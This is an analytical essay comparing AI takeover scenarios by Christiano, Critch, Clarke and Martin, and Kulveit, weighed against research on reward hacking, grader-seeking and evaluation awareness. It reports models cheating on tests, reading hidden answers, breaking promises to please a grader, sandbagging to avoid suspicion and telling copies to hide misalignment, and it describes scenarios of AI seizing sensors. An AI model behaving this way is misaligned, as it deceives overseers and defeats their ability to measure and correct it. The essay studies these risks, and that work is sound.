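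This is probably why Christiano expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to find his version implausible. If they think training usually produces some unrelated goal, they will expect a system to take power before faking the whole record becomes the easiest plan.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano gave more examples of goals a system might pick up, such as a number in a particular computer register or its own survival. Such a system might expect that scoring well in training would protect its goal from further changes. He found both this and reward hacking plausible, and thought a takeover was more likely with two possible routes than with only one.

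### Turner's argument that reward isn't the goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people were wrong to expect trained systems to care mainly about reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* deals with policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes a network after each action by the rule

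$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward $R$ only determines how much more likely the action becomes. The network doesn't need to receive $R$ as an input or represent it.

Turner therefore describes reward as strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was presumably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns about the button and could press it. But pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish, so a robot that cares about putting away rubbish has a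 reason to leave the button alone.

Some people reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals care mainly about having descendants, since evolution selected for that. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

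Theorems show that some algorithms converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answers that the theorems rely on the agent trying everything. If they applied to people, anyone who would find a drug rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to take it, even if they had never tried it.

If Turner is right, looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise is a mistake, because training won't produce a system that maximises it. That would also undermine Christiano's story, in which the systems faithfully maximise the wrong objective.

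Christiano agreed in the comments that trained systems probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions that it expects to earn reward will tend to score better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. The two do equally well only if the reward matches the task perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. For example, if a grader wrongly scores 20 of 1,000 tasks, a system that does every task properly gets 980 and one that predicts the grader gets 1,000. The human simulator beats the direct translator in the same way when some labels are wrong. He also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for reward.

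Another commenter considered early training, when reward and success at the task still go together and an agent could come to want either or both. If it mainly wants to do the task by the time it understands its own situation, it might protect that goal against later training. So it matters whether a model learns to care about its tasks before it faces tests it can exploit.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that systems wouldn't know about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. But language models process huge amounts of text about AI and reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it on its own.

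Turner also distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution to the task, while a model that rewrites its reward function is after the reward itself. An Anthropic experiment gradually led a model towards rewriting its reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner would consider himself wrong if ordinary training produced a model that tampers with its reward signal and, in more than 70% of varied tests, chooses a higher reward over finishing the task.

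### Learning not to cheat, or learning to hide it

Christiano described what might happen when people punish a model for cheating. Suppose a model breaks a server while trying to hide an error, and someone gives it a low rating. Training could teach the model not to do strange things to servers, or it could teach the model that if it does something strange, it must make sure nobody ever gives it a low rating. Both policies avoid the punishment, and Christiano thought it very unclear which one gradient descent would find.

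Christiano expected models to try some crude cheating at first and then stop, because people catch and punish crude attempts. After that, an honest model looks the same as one that is waiting for a better chance to cheat. He worried that people would add each failure they caught to the training data as an example of what not to do, which might teach a model that small misbehaviour fails and that only something much bigger could succeed.

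Christiano expected that if the danger was real, laboratory evidence of it would appear beforehand, although people would need some imagination to see how it applied to the outside world. He was less hopeful that people would act on the evidence. He guessed that nobody would give up on language models even if one threatened to kill a user's family over a bad rating.

In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano described a possible demonstration. Researchers would put an AI under an overseer who corrects it whenever it cheats, but whom a capable enough AI could disable, and then train more and more capable versions. A worrying result would be an AI that behaves well until it is capable enough to disable the overseer, then does so with no earlier failed attempts. This would reproduce the story's ending on a small scale, and it is a useful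 standard for judging what researchers have found since.

### What models do when the tests are broken

Programming tasks are a convenient place to look for cheating, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. ImpossibleBench, a collection of such tasks, changes the tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used this idea to train a cheating model. Its environment has 103 programming problems with wrong tests, which a model can pass mainly by ending the program before any test runs or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, in this environment and in a repaired version that it couldn't exploit. They repeated each run four or five times because results vary between runs.

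*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on cheating that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in 2025. At OpenAI, Baker and others found that advanced reasoning models trained on programming tasks state in their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer, that they intend to cheat. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and others found that training a model on open cheating made it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Changing the training instructions to match the rewarded behaviour more closely partly reduces this spread.

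*Shallow Beliefs* tried another remedy. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that present this kind of cheating as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. They hoped that a model that didn't regard cheating as bad wouldn't generalize from cheating to other bad behavior. The misalignment still spread.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether giving a model a good character would keep it from cheating. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, character training based on either assigned rules or values, then trained it on programming tasks it could cheat on. The character training didn't prevent cheating on ImpossibleBench tasks the model hadn't seen before.

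These results weaken the hope that a model taught to be honest will stay honest. In this experiment, habits formed beforehand didn't survive training that rewarded cheating, so even if early penalties taught the investment adviser that fraud is wrong, the lesson might not last. Neither study matches the adviser's situation perfectly, because the models met exploitable tests constantly, while the adviser would rarely meet such chances at first.

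The spread of misbehaviour also fits badly with Christiano's assumption of "correct" generalisation. A model that had learned only to make results look good to its grader would have no reason to misbehave where no grader rewards it.

### Does the model follow its user or its grader?

A model that does good work for its users behaves exactly like one that does good work for its grader, until the two disagree. Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to make them disagree. They take two copies of a model and train each on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one way of writing code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same programming tasks,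 and the researchers compute

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy writes code in style $f$. The first term is for the copy whose grader $G$ prefers $f$ and whose users $D$ prefer the alternative, and the second is for the other copy. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to describe both sides because models infer what one party wants from what another wants. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favored a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with European law and switched to that style.

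They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

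The researchers applied the method to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a run that built up its capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and European law changed much less. The grader's influence clearly grew on two of the four main sets, but the results were mixed on the other two.

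In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then it can finish its task only by using that tool. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

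| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model decides whether to falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. In one example, the late model notes in its reasoning that the leadership regards a broken promise as a failure, considers that the grader runs the tests, and breaks the promise.

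The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the larger difference, cutting the rate to 9%. This closely resembles the middle years of Christiano's story, when better audits make the machines behave. It is also a reason to worry about what such a model does when it concludes that nobody is grading honesty.

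Reinforcement learning on cheating strengthened the effect. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. In a test of one coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

These experiments are the best evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, because the models didn't just repeat old habits but changed their behavior when their beliefs about the grader changed. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but the late o3 model finds a note indicating that the grader rewards even numbers and ignores the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. That is close to Turner's original definition of a system that prefers reward to finishing its task. But the researchers hand-picked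 that transcript, and the model didn't tamper with the reward signal, which his later prediction requires it to do.

The results cover only programming-style tasks and a model without the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. The invented documents might also have favoured the grader in some way that the researchers missed. The method counts any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, so it can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

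### A measurement that depends on the cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

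METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal what was in a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends on how one scores these attempts:

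| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. The usual method's estimate of 11.3 hours is too high if METR missed some cheating, because the model then got credit for tasks it didn't really do. It is too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly.

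This is a small, real case of the problem people face in Christiano's story. METR wanted to know what the model could do, partly to judge whether it was dangerous, and the model's behaviour distorted the measurement. METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. In the story, this kind of other evidence eventually comes from machines too.

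METR found the episode somewhat reassuring. The cheating was fairly obvious, OpenAI reported incidents that its own monitoring had found, and the company had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, since such training could have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect more serious problems, such as systematic power-seeking. That seems right for problems as obvious as the cheating, but less certain for a model with a reason to hide what it is doing.

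METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result.

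### Signs of concealment

Some of this behaviour already looks like the second branch of Christiano's choice. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. In one case, that model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The machines in Christiano's story also learn to consider how their results will look to a later reviewer.

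Other work measures how much models reason about being judged. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models search for files with names like "grader.py". Signs that a model knew it was in a test rose from 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers removed this awareness, harmful hidden behaviour increased, which suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on it.

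A model can reason about its grader without cheating it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming causes no harm in itself, and that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training they examined. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical post, goes through the transcripts they published and questions whether they show metagaming. Similarly, Turner says that a model that writes "to get higher reward" might be using the phrase loosely to mean "to do well", copying it from text about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or really wanting reward. Its written reasoning often doesn't show which.

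Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss its awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal state of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of this awareness although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader. Researchers found that a later model, Claude Fable 5, represents easily cheated environments differently from others, and that this difference grows during training. When they pushed its internal state away from the representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A probe of the kind that detects tampering in the vault might find this representation.

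Telling a model that somebody may check its work doesn't always stop it from cheating. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a late version of o3 learned that a person might review its response. It still sometimes gamed the task, and it often reasoned that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so much data. The effect of a penalty depends on how likely the model thinks it is to be caught. The investment adviser in the earlier example did better from fraud whenever the chance of discovery was below 10.8%. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that an audit will happen, it will choose fraud even if the auditors never miss anything.

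The released o3 gamed this test less than the late version without safety training. A reader suggested that capabilities training creates a drive to score well, which safety training then undoes or at least masks. One of the researchers said this was his impression too. He said the biggest question was how much of the drive is undone and how much is masked, but argued that it is definitely not completely undone. It is still unclear how much of the improvement is honesty and how much is concealment, the two possibilities Christiano described in 2023.

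### How close this comes to the story

The cases above lie towards the mild end of Christiano's range of reward hacking, which runs from flattery to a joint takeover by AI systems. Models break tests, read answers they shouldn't see and sometimes disguise the result. None of these cases shows models taking lasting, coordinated control of the sensors that people use to judge them.

Current models may lack the incentive, as well as the ability, to go as far as the systems in the story. Their reward in these experiments comes at the end of a task that lasts minutes or hours, and later changes to the record don't affect it. The systems in the story train on judgments that people revise for months or years afterwards, so every later audit can change their reward. None of the studies described here trained a model this way, but developers may well start to, because it is an obvious fix for the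 cheating they see now.

The evidence favours the story's assumption over the idea that models just learn to do their tasks. At least in late capabilities training, models increasingly attend to what their grader rewards, and some act on it against the wishes of their users and developers. But a model that wants a good score from the present grader is less ambitious than Christiano's machines, which want people to approve in hindsight. It is closer to the system that cares about the data reaching its own copy, and smaller and earlier failures would satisfy it. The evidence is little help in estimating how common unrelated goals are, because a system with such a goal would also try to please its grader. *Countdown-Code* (2026) distinguishes cheating on a badly designed test from scheming, which requires deliberate deception in pursuit of a goal, and leaves open whether training on one can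 lead to the other.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used could help to tell these goals apart. Researchers could use documents to teach one copy of a model that auditors will correct today's grade next year, and another copy that grades are final. The first copy should cheat less than the second if the model cares about judgment in hindsight, but the two should behave the same if it cares only about today's grade. Researchers could also vary whether the model believes that its present work will enter its training data. A model that cares about that data should stop trying to please the grader when it thinks the work won't be included, and so might a model that behaves well only to protect another goal. Telling those two apart would probably require something like Christiano's experiment with an overseer whom the model could disable.

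## Critch's production web and the dispute over the cause

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) described several futures in which AI kills everyone although no single person, company or machine is the main cause. "Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist instead of one. Critch posted the stories on 31 March 2021, which prompted Christiano to publish his own a week later. Researchers who test models for cheating look for a fault inside a single model, such as a preference for its grader over its user. Critch thinks that researchers who look only there can miss the cause of a catastrophe.

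### The production web

In the main story, software firms use a new algorithm to build assistants that analyse a company's cash flow, work and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes as far up as the chief executive.

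The most automated companies negotiate fastest and start to trade mostly with each other. Mines, builders, power companies and robot factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry, though its real objective is a huge, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned when the software was new.

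People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies harm anyone. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

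In a faster version, all this takes a year or two. A company releases software that negotiates business deals for a fee, and within months such programs have arrangements with almost every major company. They run news sites that publish favourable stories, and they build 10,000 free houses a day. In the second year, three of the programs start to cover the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The three programs avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it between them.

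The companies in Critch's story influence the news but don't need to fake the whole record. People eventually see what is happening but can't stop it. In Christiano's story, people lose control while every report is excellent.

### Patterns that outlast their parts

Critch calls the cause a robust agent-agnostic process, and illustrates it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

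Critch retells the production web with different actors. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, the banks survive by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because faster producers displace slower ones, including people.

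Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, explained that some outcomes depend more on roles than on who fills them. To understand a multipolar failure, he would look at the structure of the whole market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. The choices of particular firms wouldn't be enough to explain it.

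The two explanations lead to different fixes. People who blame the individual systems would try to give each one a strong preference against human extinction, while people who blame the process would try to reduce the pressure to produce and help companies and countries cooperate. Critch thinks both fixes are probably necessary, and compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different terms. He also thinks some of these processes are good, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

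A reviewer who admired the post doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. This is a fair objection to the story's pace and possibly to its ending. If enough customers or governments kept supporting companies run by people, those companies wouldn't have to automate like the others, and the process wouldn't be robust.

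### Which machine is misaligned?

In the comments on the sensor story, Critch asked Christiano to name a misaligned machine and explain why it was misaligned. He couldn't tell whether "outer" in the title referred to particular machines or to all of them together. He suspected that confusion about this led researchers to expect too much from alignment solutions in a world with many agents.

Christiano answered that every machine in his story is misaligned, because each one seeks an outcome that people will judge good in hindsight. He said this was not a story in which some machines try to help people and fail because of how they interact.

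Christiano agreed that AI poses many dangers besides systems that don't try to do what their operators want, but he thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent Critch's production web as well.

In the comments under Critch's post, another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, thought the management assistants were simply not aligned with their owners. Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its systems worked for its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade and invest heavily, but would at some point spend the proceeds on things its shareholders wanted. Its AI chief executive would warn the board of the disaster ahead. If oxygen were running out, aligned machines would work as hard to secure it as the machines in the story work to secure electricity.

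Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that a system can be very close to aligned without being close enough. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. If each of a million decisions had a one in 10,000 chance of going against what people want, about a hundred almost certainly would. How much those decisions matter depends on whether people can find and reverse them.

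He then described how an AI chief executive could drift away from its board. At first they meet regularly, and the board corrects the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch thinks the AI is following instructions and the companies are failing to bargain with each other.

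Christiano called this AI a central example of misalignment. In his view, an AI is misaligned if it keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants, or if it takes the owners' property and won't return it when asked, even if daily meetings would have prevented this.

Another commenter suggested that their underlying disagreement was about how much effort the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it would be only slightly misaligned, and the main problem would be competition that leaves no time for the meetings. If correcting it took a large fraction of the effort spent training it, the main problem would be the AI. The commenter took Christiano's story as a counterexample to safety through constant vigilance, since people in the story try vigilance and it works only for a while.

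Christiano seems right about the original production web, because its companies have opaque objectives that their owners never chose. Critch's later example is better evidence for his own view, because the board hears an honest warning and overrules it. Even in that example, the company has to stop serving its owners at some point, and honest warnings don't explain why it would. But Critch's point about competition holds whatever one calls the cause. Boards choose the worse-aligned system because it is faster, much as people in Christiano's story keep using the unaligned benchmark because no safe alternative is as useful.

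### What it costs to keep people

Christiano also doubted that companies that care about people would lose to companies that don't, because keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of a much larger economy. A company or country could invest almost all the rest, just as a rival with no interest in people would.

He gave an example in which everyone else saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, this person's share of it has fallen by about half. That may even be too pessimistic. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fraction of the original share that remains is

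$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1}\approx 0.69$$

so the loss is about a third. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he was worried about the early years of rapid change. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them comes to care more about efficiency, too gradually to alarm any leader, and makes its culture more productive. The other culture has to keep up, and the easiest way is to copy the group or invest in it. The group's methods spread through both cultures until the people who wanted to preserve human values have little power left. He thought groups with simple shared aims might also cooperate with each other more easily than groups with complicated ones.

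Christiano asked for an example of that cooperation. Suppose the US and China each have an industry that makes widgets. A US firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business to them, so competition wouldn't favour such firms. A firm that sold its methods for a good price would be doing what the US wanted anyway. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But ordinary companies working for their shareholders would make the same deal, so the example doesn't show why production would win out over people.

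Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued against Critch that a few great powers could stop the race. He noted that the US, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion for the world. In his argument, AI advisers aligned with these governments would tell them that the race was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. The governments would be few enough to make a deal and strong enough to impose it on companies and small countries. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of each system with its own user would remove most of the risk.

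Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures in a race would reduce their control over AI until everyone died this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%. Shulman accepted that the US and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, although he thought they probably wouldn't.

Critch's flash war story is a better example of disaster with aligned systems. Two countries each have a system that detects attacks and responds with all-out retaliation, and one system malfunctions. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if the system misinforms them. In another commenter's variant, both sides' military AIs sincerely advise a policy of instant retaliation because they aren't as competent as their governments think.

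Shulman replied that an AI trusted with nuclear weapons should be good enough to forecast such a war. The commenter answered that leaders might assume that a system that beats people at many tasks must also be good at forecasting war. That mistake is plausible, and it could be fatal even if the systems had no bad motives. It differs from the slow loss of control in the production web, where people have years to notice that the advice is bad.

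### Removing either cause

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, found the two stories very similar. Critch's presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano's presents it as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that neither story would seem very plausible if either failure were eliminated or made much less bad.

The remaining disagreement is about how dangerous competition would be if systems were aligned. Suppose $m$ is the chance that powerful systems are misaligned and $c$ the chance that people fail to coordinate. Assume for simplicity that the two are independent, that both together always cause a catastrophe, and that failed coordination between aligned systems causes one with probability $k$. The total risk is then

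$$mc + (1-m)\,c\,k$$

Take the invented values $m$ = 0.4 and $c$ = 0.5. If $k$ is 0.02, the risk is about 21%, and solving alignment reduces it to 1%. If $k$ is 0.4, the risk is 32%, and solving alignment reduces it only to 20%. Christiano and Shulman's arguments imply a low $k$, at least for competition between companies, and Critch's imply a higher one. Perfect coordination would remove the risk in this simple model for either value of $k$, but it may be much harder to achieve than alignment.

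They also disagreed about what new researchers should do. Critch expected rich technology companies to work hard on making their systems obey, so he thought an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain. Christiano thought progress was easier in alignment, and was sceptical of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch recommended. Shah leaned towards alignment for technical research, but thought that for most people the choice mattered less than which subject interested them more.

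### How much the machines' training takes in

Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven AI takeover scenarios in two posts in September 2021. The seven included Christiano's and Critch's stories and the older idea of a single AI that suddenly becomes far more capable than people. Clarke and Martin classified the scenarios by how fast AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have.

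Two of the scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In the first, people slowly lose influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes. In the second, systems seek influence for its own sake, behave well while that helps them, and break away from human control together during a crisis such as a war.

Clarke and Martin used the idea of a "sensory window" to compare the stories about systems with a badly chosen objective. The window is the part of the world that affects a system's training, including camera footage, people's ratings and figures such as unemployment. Training favours systems that make the view through the window look good, whatever happens outside it.

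For example, suppose a factory drains a town's well. If the townspeople's complaints count in its training, the system learns to leave the well alone or to suppress the complaints. If it trains only on tonnes shipped, it keeps draining the well even though the whole town knows. Clarke and Martin concluded that a narrower window leads to more warning accidents and an earlier loss of control.

| Story | The window | Warning accidents | Point of no return | People at the end |
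|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily measured goals, 2019 | Large and rich | Fewest | Latest, with no clear moment | Perhaps an even chance that the machines leave some alone |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Smaller and easier to fool | More, or worse | Earlier | Dead or powerless, with death much more likely |
| Production web | Little besides production | Most, or worst | Earliest | Extinct |

Systems that need people's approval would have to keep people satisfied until they could fool every sensor. Systems that maximise only production could start using up the water as soon as nobody could stop them. If the sensors show people clearly, killing people would also lower the score of a system that needs approval, while a system that maximises production would gain nothing by keeping them alive.

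Clarke and Martin's ranking of the two Christiano stories is debatable, because the reported crime and paper profits of the 2019 story are cruder measures than the judgment in hindsight that people use in the 2021 story, with its audits and hundreds of cameras. But Christiano's comments on the 2019 post support their ranking. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. If they didn't, he expected that in the median case they would still avoid the most overt failures, such as machines that compromise sensors and kill people, for a long time. He therefore seems to have regarded the slow loss of influence as the more typical failure, and the seizure of the sensors as what happens when people solve less of the problem.

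### When piecemeal fixes are enough

The second post added "hackability", the degree to which short-term, case-by-case fixes can keep systems aligned in the situations they meet in practice. If hackability is high, people can correct each fault as it appears and never need a general solution, but if it is low, a corrected system soon goes wrong in a new way. Clarke and Martin rate it as moderate in the story about easily measured goals and lower in Christiano's 2021 story, where people try many more fixes and still lose everything.

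Low hackability doesn't always make a disaster more likely. If fixes fail quickly and publicly, people may see enough accidents to stop developing the technology. In the most dangerous cases, the fixes work long enough for people to rely on the systems, then fail when the systems are much more powerful, as the penalties and extra cameras do in Christiano's story.

A story in which AI improves slowly also needs a reason for people to keep using it after accidents. Clarke and Martin thought Critch's production web needed especially strong competitive pressure, since its companies do obvious damage for years. They compared a world that ignored many worsening accidents to an imaginary 1950s in which the US and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where doing so gave them a temporary advantage. Real governments have been more careful than that, although they have been slow to deal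 with climate change.

Their two posts differ on how much pressure Christiano's 2021 story needs. According to the first, it probably needs more than the 2019 story about easily measured goals, because people see more warnings. According to the second, it needs less, because people coordinate better to fix mistakes. The second view fits Christiano's remark that society in his story handles AI more competently than he expected. The pressure still has to be strong enough that nobody stops, so the amount needed depends on how persuasive the remaining warnings are.

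### Losing influence without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and others argued that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need soldiers and taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

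In this ending, unlike Christiano's, no machine has to deceive anybody, and the cameras can go on working. People could read accurate reports of their own shrinking income and influence. The change comes through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI where people used to work, rather than on one night when the machines take the data centres. In that respect this ending is closer to the production web, but Critch's companies end up with objectives their owners don't share, while here the owners might get everything they ask for.

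Christiano's replies to Critch apply here too. If aligned systems serve their owners, the owners don't lose their share of the economy just because they spend a little on living well. Honest advisers would also warn governments of what was coming while voters still had some power over them.

But these replies mostly explain how people who own something would be protected. Christiano accepted in the 2021 discussion that the present economy serves investors, managers and skilled workers better than the typical worker on a production line. He called this a really important complaint, but separate from whether companies fail their shareholders. Kulveit and his co-authors consider it much closer to the main problem, because people without property influence the economy mainly by working. Taxes could make up for lost wages, but only while people can make governments collect them. In a follow-up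 post the next month, Kulveit described how people often play down the danger in one institution by assuming another will correct it.

Christiano's view of delegation partly supports this concern. He told Filan that after people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other options, and the system is powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose taking it back. People can reach that point without any fake footage. Whether the result is a disaster depends on what the AI systems want, which is Christiano's question, and on whose instructions they follow, which is closer to Kulveit's.

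### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The accuracy of the records is probably the most useful evidence about the cause. In Christiano's story, the reports improve while independent checks increasingly disagree with them. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, genuine statistics could show declines in wages, tax revenue from workers and politicians' attention to voters. In Critch's production web, companies should continue to cause visible damage, such as empty reservoirs, after everybody knows about it.

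These checks work only before machines control the records. If the reports are excellent and no one can test them independently, the world could be in the boom, when the gains are real, or in the period after the seizure.

Evidence could also come from what happens when an owner orders a system to stop. If the system resists or hides what it is doing, that supports Christiano's explanation. If it stops at once, but the owner soon restarts it because rivals are catching up, that supports Critch's. But an owner who restarts it because the forecasts look wonderful may be relying on reports from a misaligned system.

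Replacing one company or model with another would not distinguish Critch's explanation from Christiano's if developers trained the replacement in the same way, because both men would expect the outcome to persist. A useful test would require a different training method, one that researchers had good reason to think produces honest systems.

Researchers could test this on a small scale with simulated companies that draw water from one river. Some would have managers trained to score well on quarterly reports, and others would have managers that reliably tell their owners the truth and follow their wishes. The owners would be able to make binding agreements about the water in only half of the runs. If Christiano is right, the honest managers should do much less damage even without agreements, because they would warn their owners and look for a deal. If Critch is right, the river should often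 run dry without agreements even when the managers are honest. Shah's view implies that most of the damage should come from runs that combine managers trained on quarterly reports with a lack of binding agreements.

The result would depend heavily on the simulation's rules, especially on how much a company loses by holding back. It would also be weak evidence about Kulveit's concern unless the simulation included people who own no company and can offer only their work.

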